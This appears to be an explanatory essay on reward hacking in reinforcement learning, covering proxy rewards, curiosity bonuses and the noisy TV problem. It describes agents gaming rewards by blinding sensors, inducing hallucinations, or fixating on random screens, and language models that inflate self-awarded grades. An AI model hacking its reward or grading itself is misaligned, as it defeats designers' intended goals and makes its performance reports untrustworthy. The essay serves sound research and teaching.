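# Reward hacking by sensory stimulation, and its parallels with dopamine and addiction

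## Rewards, proxy rewards and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial agent that learns from rewards collects a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. The standard example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no mess. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that it could also shut its eyes.

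The robot is made up, but researchers have since watched real agents in video games get more reward from what they sensed without doing the task. People also sometimes seek stimulation at the expense of their goals, and the brain chemical dopamine seems to carry a signal much like the one many artificial agents learn from. How similar the two signals are depends on the details of how these agents learn.

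### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, without being shown the right actions. At each time step, the world is in some state. For a cleaning robot, the state might include where the dirt is, where the robot is and how full its battery is. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, such as a camera image of half a room. It then takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training changes the policy.

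Training aims to maximize the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. If the future rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy.

Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on which its camera shows no mess and 0 otherwise, that γ is 0.9, and that cleaning the office takes five steps. Cleaning brings five zeros and then a 1 on every later step, for a return of about 5.9. Shutting its eyes at once brings a 1 on every step from the start, for a return of 10. The robot will therefore learn to shut its eyes, even though its learning algorithm is working correctly. The designer, who cares about the office and not the camera image, would score the first plan at 5.9 and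 the second at 0. Shutting its eyes gives the robot no more reward per step than a clean office does, but the reward starts sooner, which is why Amodei and colleagues say that capping the reward would not prevent this behavior.

### The temporal-difference error

The agent has to estimate the values. It could wait until the end and add up the rewards it received. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results for a quicker approach, temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains the idea with a commute. A driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes she is stuck in a jam and expects to need another 25. She can start raising her original estimate towards 50 right away, without waiting until she gets home.

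The temporal-difference error measures how far off the old estimate was:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the estimated value of the state the agent is leaving, r is the reward it receives during the transition, and V(next) is the estimated value of the state it enters. A positive error means things are going better than estimated, and a negative error means they are going worse. The agent then multiplies the error by a fraction called the step size and adds the result to V(now). Many agents also use the error to adjust their policy, making an action more likely when a positive error follows it.

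A small example shows how the error behaves over time. The agent waits, a light comes on (the cue), and one step later a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. Let γ be 1, let the step size be 0.5, and let V(cue) start at 0. Assume that nothing predicts the light, so the value of waiting stays at 0. Each trial then has two errors. When the light comes on, there is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + V(cue) − 0, or V(cue). When the reward arrives, nothing comes after it, so the error is 1 + 0 − V(cue).

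| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the reward | V(cue) after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The error moves from the reward to the cue. In the first trial the reward comes as a complete surprise and the light means nothing. By the tenth the light produces nearly all of the error and the reward almost none. If the reward then fails to arrive in the eleventh trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.999, or about −1. (With γ at 0.9 the error at the cue would settle at 0.9, because the reward is still a step away. And if something reliably came before the light, the error would creep back further, to that earlier event.)

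The agent still values the reward after the error vanishes. The error changes the estimates, but the agent uses the estimates themselves to choose. V(cue) is now close to 1, so an agent that could switch the light on would keep doing so. The reward r enters the formula only as a number. If the 1 came from a dark camera instead of a clean floor, the error would travel backwards in the same way, and the robot would come to value whatever reliably precedes the dark.

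### Proxy rewards and how they fail

The number comes from a source such as a sensor, a score counter or a person's verdict. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to do the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. The observed reward is nearly always a proxy reward, a signal that training maximises and that stands in for the designer's goal. For example, the cleaning robot's designer wants a clean office, but the robot can only check whether the office is clean through its camera. Proxy rewards are also common in training language models. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes learning from rewards as central to how developers refine these models after their initial training. The reward often comes from a second model,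 trained on people's comparisons of answers, that serves as a proxy for their judgement.

Reward hacking is obtaining a high proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the two rewards never rank policies in opposite orders. If it rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the true reward is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The researchers also proved that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones,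 every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

The result is strong, but it only concerns what could happen. Training may never encounter the reversed pair of policies, and by this standard almost every useful proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. An engineer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two correlate when people drive normally. Laidlaw et al. therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some ordinary "base policy" visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. They tested this on simulated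 traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model learning from human feedback. In all four, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down under optimisation, and the true reward fell below the base policy's level. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition by training agents against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies.

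The cleaning robot fits this account well. As long as it keeps its eyes open, "no mess in view" and "no mess" go together, and the link only breaks when optimisation leads the robot to close them. But under this account, an agent that does slightly better than its base policy and then gets stuck in front of something interesting would not be hacking its reward, however little of the task it completed. For such cases, the looser wording, a high proxy reward without the goal, seems better.

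### Why designers add intrinsic rewards

Designers use proxies despite these risks mainly because rewarding only the goal can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. When every reward so far has been 0 and every estimate is 0, the temporal-difference error δ is 0 at every step. The agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can start to improve, and in a hard task it may never do so.

In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reports that this happens so rarely that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore tend to reward the game score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents responded by staying on the early levels and killing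 monsters there, making no progress towards the amulet.

Another remedy is to train the agent to maximise a weighted sum of the extrinsic reward for the task and an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. The intrinsic reward is usually for novelty, meaning that the agent is rewarded for reaching situations it has not met before. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) instead built an intrinsic reward from a language model's preferences between the short messages that NetHack displays, and combined it with the task reward. On two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained with this combined reward made significant progress. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, and adding a standard curiosity reward did not help.

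An intrinsic reward is still a proxy, and it is computed from the agent's own input. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that the programmer Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, a game in which tens of thousands of actions can go by before the first significant reward. His program kept shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match among them. The agent quickly learned to leave the starting room, but then it settled in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so standing there was a much easier way to get reward than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty and the agent moved on. This is a case of the noisy TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for curiosity is drawn to input that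 never becomes predictable.

### Where stimulation enters

The flower-watching agent and the robot with its eyes shut have something in common that many reward hackers lack. Each raises its proxy reward by seeking or producing sensory input, and "capture by stimulation" is a convenient name for that. There are three places where the stimulation can enter:

- Unpredictable events in the world can supply an agent with endless novelty while its sensors work exactly as they should.
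- An agent can cover, distort or feed the sensor, so that its input shows a success that has not happened.
- An agent can drive the reward channel itself, so that the number goes up whatever the sensors show.

Everitt and colleagues would class interfering with the sensor or the reward channel as reward tampering. Many writers use the term "wireheading" for driving the reward channel directly.

*Parenting* (2019) contains a deliberately simple example of reward hacking through the sensor. An agent in a small grid of squares has to water dry plants, but stepping into a bucket makes the entire garden look green to it. If the reward counts green squares, the agent will go to the bucket.

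Klissarov and colleagues found an unplanned case when they gave NetHack agents the task of finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agents with the combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. They had learned to survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, kill it, and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent would stand near a monster without attacking until it happened to look like the oracle, and the software would record a success. The agents obtained the extrinsic reward this way, so the problem is not confined to curiosity. The intrinsic reward did play a part, since agents with the task reward alone never discovered the trick. Slightly rewording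 the prompt for the language model led to agents that went down the dungeon as intended.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the reward channel by letting small language models grade their own work and using the grade as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, accuracy was about 0.20. A self-awarded grade is "sensory" only in a loose sense, but the reward depends only on that grade, and the model produces it.

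Many cases of reward hacking don't involve sensory stimulation. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) cites a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The score accurately recorded the targets the boat hit, but it measured the wrong thing.

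One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing the input used to compute the reward with a plain, truthful summary of the situation. The boat's score would not change. The robot with its eyes shut would lose its reward, because the summary would include the mess. The hallucinating agent would lose its reward too, as would the agent in Pokémon, since its summary would show only that it was still standing by some flowers. Dharna and colleagues agree that such a summary would have prevented the Pokémon trap, but they suspect that the agent might then find novelty in the summaries themselves.

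A few cases are borderline under this test. A Minecraft agent from the same collection learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment. This made the item appear among its possessions, and the reward function counted it as obtained, although the agent had not crafted it and could not use it. This looks like an ordinary scoring bug, and the agent was not drawn to any spectacle. But a truthful summary would have removed the reward, because the reward was based on what the agent appeared to have.

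## Curiosity rewards and the noisy TV problem

The Pokémon agent that stopped among the flowers was rewarded for seeing screens unlike those in its memory. Researchers have defined curiosity in several other ways, and the definition strongly affects what can trap an agent. A screen of random pictures can reward an agent indefinitely under one definition and give it almost no reward under another.

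### Four curiosity rewards

The simplest approach is to count visits. An agent that has been in a state N times gets a reward of 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because uncertainty about an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an algorithm published by Strehl and Littman in 2008, which counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and has a mathematical limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy.

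Other designers reward surprise. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and the reward is the size of the model's error. Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) describes an early version. Schmidhuber (2010) described the reward in his first such system as proportional to the model's prediction errors.

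When the observation is an image, the obvious thing to predict is its pixels. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, argued against this with the example of leaves moving in a breeze. It is very hard to predict where each leaf will be, so the agent would stay curious about the leaves although they make no difference to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses two networks to avoid this. One network sees the observations before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. To do so it condenses each image into a list of numbers, its features, and training does not push it to keep anything unrelated to the agent's actions. The other network predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The reward is

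r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(next) − φ(next)‖²

Here φ(next) stands for the features of the next observation, φ̂(next) for the predicted features, and η for a scaling factor. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a different thing to predict. They took a neural network f with random weights and never trained it. Its output for an observation is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same observation. A second network, f̂, learns to copy these outputs on the observations that the agent meets, and its error is the reward:

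r = ‖f̂(next) − f(next)‖²

The error should be small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. To check this, the researchers trained f̂ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new examples of it.

Finally, an agent can earn reward for learning something. In *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the agent holds a probability distribution over possible models of its world, and the reward is the amount by which a new observation changes that distribution:

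r = D_KL[ p(θ | history and new observation) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's unknown settings. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, in nats if the logarithms are natural. This quantity is the information gain. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues approximated it.

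### A coin flip on a screen

Suppose a screen shows the result of a new fair coin flip, 1 for heads or 0 for tails, each time the agent looks at it. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.5², or 0.25, whichever side comes up. More training cannot reduce this error.

The count bonus does not depend on the outcome. If every look counts as a visit to the same situation, the bonus after 100 looks is 1/√100, or 0.1.

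To calculate the information gain, we can assume that the agent doesn't know the coin is fair and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before the first flip, its uncertainty about the result is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An average of 0.5 nats would remain under this prior even if the agent knew the coin's true probability of heads. The difference, 0.193 nats, is what it can expect to learn from the flip. After 50 heads and 50 tails, its uncertainty about the next flip is still 0.693 nats, but 0.688 of that would remain if it knew the true probability, so it can expect to learn only 0.005 nats.

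| | Squared prediction error | Count bonus | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip | 0.25 | 1 | 0.193 |
| After 10 flips | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.040 |
| After 100 flips | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| After 1,000 flips | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of heads and tails. Random network distillation has no column because its numbers depend on the networks. Its reward would also fade, because the agent sees only two pictures and f gives each a fixed output that f̂ can learn.

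The harm done by the constant 0.25 depends on the weight the designer gives the intrinsic reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 1, watching the coin forever has a return of 0.25/(1 − 0.99), or 25. Reaching a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode has a return of at most 1, so the agent should watch the coin. With a weight of 0.01, watching has a return of 0.25, and the goal is the better choice if it is less than about 138 steps away. But a weight that small also weakens the curiosity that was supposed to lead the agent to the goal.

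*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from limited data and can be reduced with more experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and no amount of data will remove it. At the first flip, the agent has 0.193 nats of epistemic uncertainty and 0.5 nats of aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that earns reward for prediction error is rewarded for both.

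In practice, an agent can also remain uncertain about things it could in principle learn to predict. The distillation paper lists four reasons for a large prediction error: too little data, real randomness, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates that the agent is somewhere new. An agent can therefore get stuck on an event that follows strict rules if its model is too weak to learn them.

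### A screen that never repeats

The count bonus faded because the agent kept returning to the same situation. If we replace the coin with a small screen of 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white at random, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pictures, about 18 billion billion, so the agent will almost certainly never see one twice. If each picture is a separate state, N is 1 every time and the bonus stays at 1, which is similar to what happened with the agent in Pokémon.

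Even without a noisy screen, an agent that sees images rarely gets exactly the same one twice, so Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They train a model that assigns a probability to each picture. Call this probability ρ before the agent sees the picture and ρ′ after it has seen the picture once more. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a picture has made up 5 of the last 10, then ρ is 5/10, ρ′ is 6/11, and N̂ is 5. The advantage of a pseudo-count is that a new picture resembling familiar ones can have a high count, because seeing it hardly changes the model.

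The pseudo-count bonus shrinks on the noisy screen, but slowly. If a model learns each of the 64 pixels separately, starting from a uniform prior, then after 100 random pictures a new one has a pseudo-count of about 1.2, and the bonus is still above 0.9. After 1,000 pictures, the pseudo-count is about 15 and the bonus about 0.26. With more pixels, the bonus takes longer to shrink. Pathak and colleagues therefore had reason to say that visit counts, and their extensions to images, suffer from the same problem as pixel prediction.

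The expected information gain does fall, from 64 × 0.193, or about 12 nats, to about 0.3 nats after 100 pictures for an agent that treats the pixels as 64 separate coins. The outcome is less certain for distillation. The output of f is fixed for every picture, so it has no randomness, but f̂ has to reproduce it for pictures it has never seen. The reward fades only if what f̂ learned from earlier noise carries over to new noise.

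*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an agent with a remote control that switches a television to a random channel from a limited set. Once the agent has seen every show, none of the pictures is new, so a count bonus would shrink. But the agent still can't predict which show will come next, so each press continues to earn a reward for surprise.

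### What curiosity achieved in games

These rewards became popular because they worked where extrinsic reward alone did not. Pathak and colleagues put agents in a nine-room maze in the game Doom, where the only extrinsic reward was 1 for finding a vest. Starting about 270 steps from the vest, agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to find it every time, while agents without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agents achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way.

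In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the extrinsic reward from 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents earned reward only for prediction error and received no signal when a game ended. They still scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features they used. With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Dying sent agents back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well, so they learned to stay alive.

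The researchers' explanation is that game designers lay out games to keep showing players something new as they progress. Novelty is then a good proxy for success, though not in every game. In Pong, the agent's rallies got longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces instead of points. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and very rare rewards, became the standard test. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used a bonus based on pseudo-counts, consistently got through 15 rooms. The distillation agent often found 22, and it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*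 described distillation as the first method to beat the human average on the game. In Pitfall!, another Atari game, however, the method never found a positive reward.

### The television in the maze

The *Large-Scale Study* found no sign of agents getting stuck on randomness in the games, so the researchers built an environment to provoke it. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

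The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tried two versions of the prediction-error reward, one with features from an untrained random network and one with features learned as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The television drastically slowed learning in both, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when the runs went on long enough.

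*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent as learning to switch channels forever, which is a stronger claim than Burda and colleagues made. Their experiment was small, and they generally averaged three runs per curve. It is good evidence that a controllable television can delay a curious agent for a long time, but it doesn't show that the agent can never leave.

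A few months later, the same problem appeared in a game where nobody had deliberately added it. For comparison with distillation, Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge to seek errors in predicting what would happen next. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, a common way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore could not know whether one more step would take it across. It went back and forth between the rooms, where the prediction error stayed high, and averaged 400 points, well below the agent with no curiosity.

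Distillation avoided that trap, but once the agent had collected all the rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep their novelty reward high. The agent had already scored what it could, so this is at most a mild case of capture by stimulation.

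### Noise that the agent can switch on

Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is already present in the environment from noise that the agent triggers with an action. The difference matters because agents learn by comparing actions. Static that fills a corner of the view wherever the agent goes adds about the same prediction error to every step, so it doesn't favour any policy. A television fixed in one room favours policies that take the agent to that room and keep it there. If the agent can trigger the noise with a remote control, it doesn't have to go anywhere. The reward arrives one step after the press, so discounting barely reduces it, and temporal-difference learning can quickly link it to the button.

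A button that changes the television picture also gets around the main defence of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Pathak and colleagues tested that defence by covering 40% of the agent's view of the Doom maze with white noise that it could not control. The agent still learned to find the vest, while a version that predicted pixels struggled, although it had managed the same task without the noise. But if the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, a change is good evidence that the agent pressed it. Training a network to guess the agent's actions would therefore favour features that include the television.

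Noise that an agent can switch on is closer to self-stimulation than noise it only watches. An agent that stares at a waterfall is seeking input that the world happens to provide, while an agent with a remote control produces the input itself, and pressing the button changes only what the agent senses. Burda and colleagues write in the *Large-Scale Study* that an agent that is itself the source of the randomness can reward itself without making any progress. It can raise its reward at any time without tampering with it, since the reward function and the camera both work as intended.

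Savinov and colleagues found a natural example in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes whose standard controls include a gun. Firing it didn't help agents find the goal, but those with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition. The "noise" here came from a weakness in the agent's own model. In a blog post about the same work, Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the effect of a shot on a wall is predictable in theory, but predicting it apparently takes a better grasp of physics than the agent has.

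Without the extrinsic reward, the agent with the curiosity module covered much less of the maze, scoring 72, than the same algorithm with no reward at all, which amounts to moving at random and scored 191. Removing the gun hardly helped, as the curiosity agent scored 87 and the random one 217. From the videos, the researchers guessed that the curiosity agent now stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the whole view.

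"Episodic Curiosity through Reachability" proposes a reward that should be less vulnerable to the noisy TV problem. The agent remembers what it has seen during the episode, and a network estimates how many steps it would take to get from each remembered observation to the current one. The agent earns a bonus only if the current observation is more than a few steps from everything in memory. A new TV channel is one button press away from the previous one, so switching channels should earn little.

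To test this, Savinov and colleagues filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pictures, which changed at every step in one condition and only when the agent used a special action in another. The agents had two minutes to reach a goal in a random maze as often as they could, for 10 points each time. The "very sparse" version always started them away from the goal. The table gives average scores over 30 runs. The "map oracle" is an agent that earns a bonus for each new square of the maze it enters. This bonus is based on the agent's true position, so the television can't affect it.

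| Agent | Sparse: no TV | Sparse: constant noise | Sparse: noise on demand | Very sparse: no TV | Very sparse: constant noise | Very sparse: noise on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Memory-based curiosity | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Map oracle | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

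Most of the fall from 23.8 to 7.6 probably came from the television blocking the view rather than from the agent's attraction to it. The agent with no curiosity lost slightly more points, falling from 27.0 to 9.8, and even the map oracle lost about a third of its score. The picture covers a quarter of the view, so it hides part of the maze and makes it harder to learn from what is left.

The very sparse task isolates the effect of curiosity better. Constant noise did not change the performance of the agent without curiosity, but the agent with the curiosity module went from slightly better than that agent to worse. This counts against the claim that the module ignores noise the agent cannot control, although Savinov and colleagues used different mazes and a different learning algorithm from Pathak and colleagues, and the results varied a lot between runs.

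The scores only partly support the idea that switchable noise is worse. The switch barely affected the curiosity module's scores, but it cut the memory-based agent's score from 28.2 to 18.9 on one task and from 26.0 to 12.5 on the other. The map oracle's scores did not fall when it had the same extra action, so the drop probably wasn't caused just by adding a useless button. The researchers also tried a button that showed a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animals. On the sparse task, the memory-based agent scored 24.3 with 3 animals and 18.5 with 30.

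### Why designers keep using these rewards

One reason is that random network distillation takes little computation, adding only a single pass through a network for each batch of observations. It also works with many simulations running in parallel. Burda and colleagues acknowledged in the distillation paper that rewarding the improvement in predictions would deal with randomness more directly, but they considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale up. Bellemare and colleagues also combined their own results with an earlier proof to argue that a reward for information gain fades too fast, so an agent relying on it may stop exploring before it has found the best policy.

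Many tasks also have no equivalent of the noisy TV. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) describes an agent that searches for drug molecules with a distillation reward, which its designers chose as a simple and efficient way to explore. The agent's input is the graph of a molecule, which contains little that could change unpredictably.

Researchers have continued to repair these rewards. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), distillation is sensitive to how the random network is set up, and its reward disappears as the second network learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) uses random targets, which are meant to make the bonus more consistent. Counting has also revived, though it is still not the dominant approach. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement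 Learning* (2023) trains a network to predict a random +1 or −1 drawn at each visit to a state. The network's best prediction is the average of the draws so far. After n visits the square of that average is about 1/n, so it can be used to estimate the number of visits.

It is unclear whether distillation works for the reason its designers gave. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal found that distillation improves exploration but neither measures novelty accurately nor leads agents to maximise it well. If they are right, good game scores are weak evidence of how an agent with the same reward would behave in front of a noisy screen.

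As of 2025, Hou and colleagues still considered exploration around noisy TVs an open problem. In their view, most existing ways of separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty need either strong assumptions about the agent's environment or a lot of data. An agent that has to collect that data first will spend its early training on the noise.

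## Rewarding what is learned instead of what surprises

The main proposed solution to the noisy TV problem is to reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making bad ones. An agent can't get better at predicting static, so static should earn it no reward. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, the same year as his reward for prediction error, but improvement has proved much harder to measure than error.

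### Measuring improvement

In the simplest version, the agent makes a prediction, sees what happens, trains its model on that one observation, and checks how much better the updated model would have done. The reward is the agent's learning progress:

r = e(before) − e(after)

Here, e is the prediction error on that observation. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) write the same reward as the observation's log-probability under the updated model minus its log-probability under the old one. A familiar picture earns little reward because the model already predicts it well, and a random picture should earn little because seeing it doesn't improve the model.

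An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error can still collect reward when there is nothing to learn, because training on an observation usually reduces the error on that observation anyway. Suppose an agent has already learned to predict 0.5 for a fair coin, and the coin comes up heads, or 1. If training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome, to 0.55, the squared error on this flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, and the agent receives a reward of about 0.05. But the new prediction is slightly worse for future flips, with an average squared error of 0.2525 instead of 0.25. As long as the model keeps taking steps of this size, the agent will keep receiving about 0.05 per flip, roughly a fifth of what it would receive if it were rewarded for the prediction error itself.

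### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, took a different route, which was to estimate the noise and subtract it from the error. Their network predicts the next observation and also a variance for each pixel, meaning how far the pixel is likely to be from its predicted value. The reward is

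r = ‖actual − predicted‖² − η × (sum of the predicted variances)

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. To learn the variances, the network minimises its squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus λ times the logarithm of that variance. Predicting a huge variance makes the first term small but the second one large. With λ at 1, the best variance to predict is the average squared error, which for the coin is 0.25. With η also at 1, the coin then earns 0.25 − 0.25, or 0.

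The researchers tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes. They gave agents an action that did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random values. Agents with a plain prediction-error reward explored far less of the maze when they had this action, while the noise-subtracting agents were almost unaffected.

Two methods that many researchers had thought safe also did badly in some of the experiments. Random network distillation doesn't predict what happens next, so it seemed immune to unpredictable events. It explored MiniGrid well without the noise action but poorly with it. The second method, an ensemble, consists of several models, and the agent is rewarded where their predictions disagree. In theory, the models all learn to make the same prediction about static, so static should earn little reward. The ensemble coped with the noise in MiniGrid but failed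 in Super Mario Bros., where an extra action filled the screen with random pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both methods fail when the noise contains many new images.

They also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze. An agent rewarded only by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the new positions of the banks. When noise subtraction was added to the module, the agent escaped the trap.

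However, λ has to be tuned. With λ at 0.1, agents in MiniGrid found 100 new states without the noise action and 92 with it. With λ at 1, they found 85 without it and 5 with it. A designer who doesn't know what kind of noise the agent will meet could easily choose the wrong value. The variance estimates may also be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent is supposed to explore.

### Predicting the model's own errors

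Two more recent methods train a second network to predict how large the first network's errors will be. In Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, the agent updates its main model at regular intervals. The second network, the error model, learns from a queue of recent errors how badly the previous version of the main model did for each observation and action. The reward is

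r = (predicted log error of the previous version) − (log error of the current version)

For the coin, both terms are about log 0.25, so the reward is about 0. The current version has not yet trained on the observation it is predicting, so the agent no longer gets a reward for fitting a flip it has just seen.

The agent could instead store the previous version of the model and run it again. Hou and colleagues argue against this by proving that comparison with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. They also proved that if the reward uses an expected error instead, it is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call this relationship monotone, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger gain always brings a larger reward. The proofs also assume the same bell-shaped noise everywhere,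 so they don't cover a world where only the television is noisy.

The method's main practical advantage is that its rewards for noise disappear quickly. In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning Progress Monitoring's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then its rewards for the two differed, so an agent would have preferred the random digits for a while. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those in memory, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout the test.

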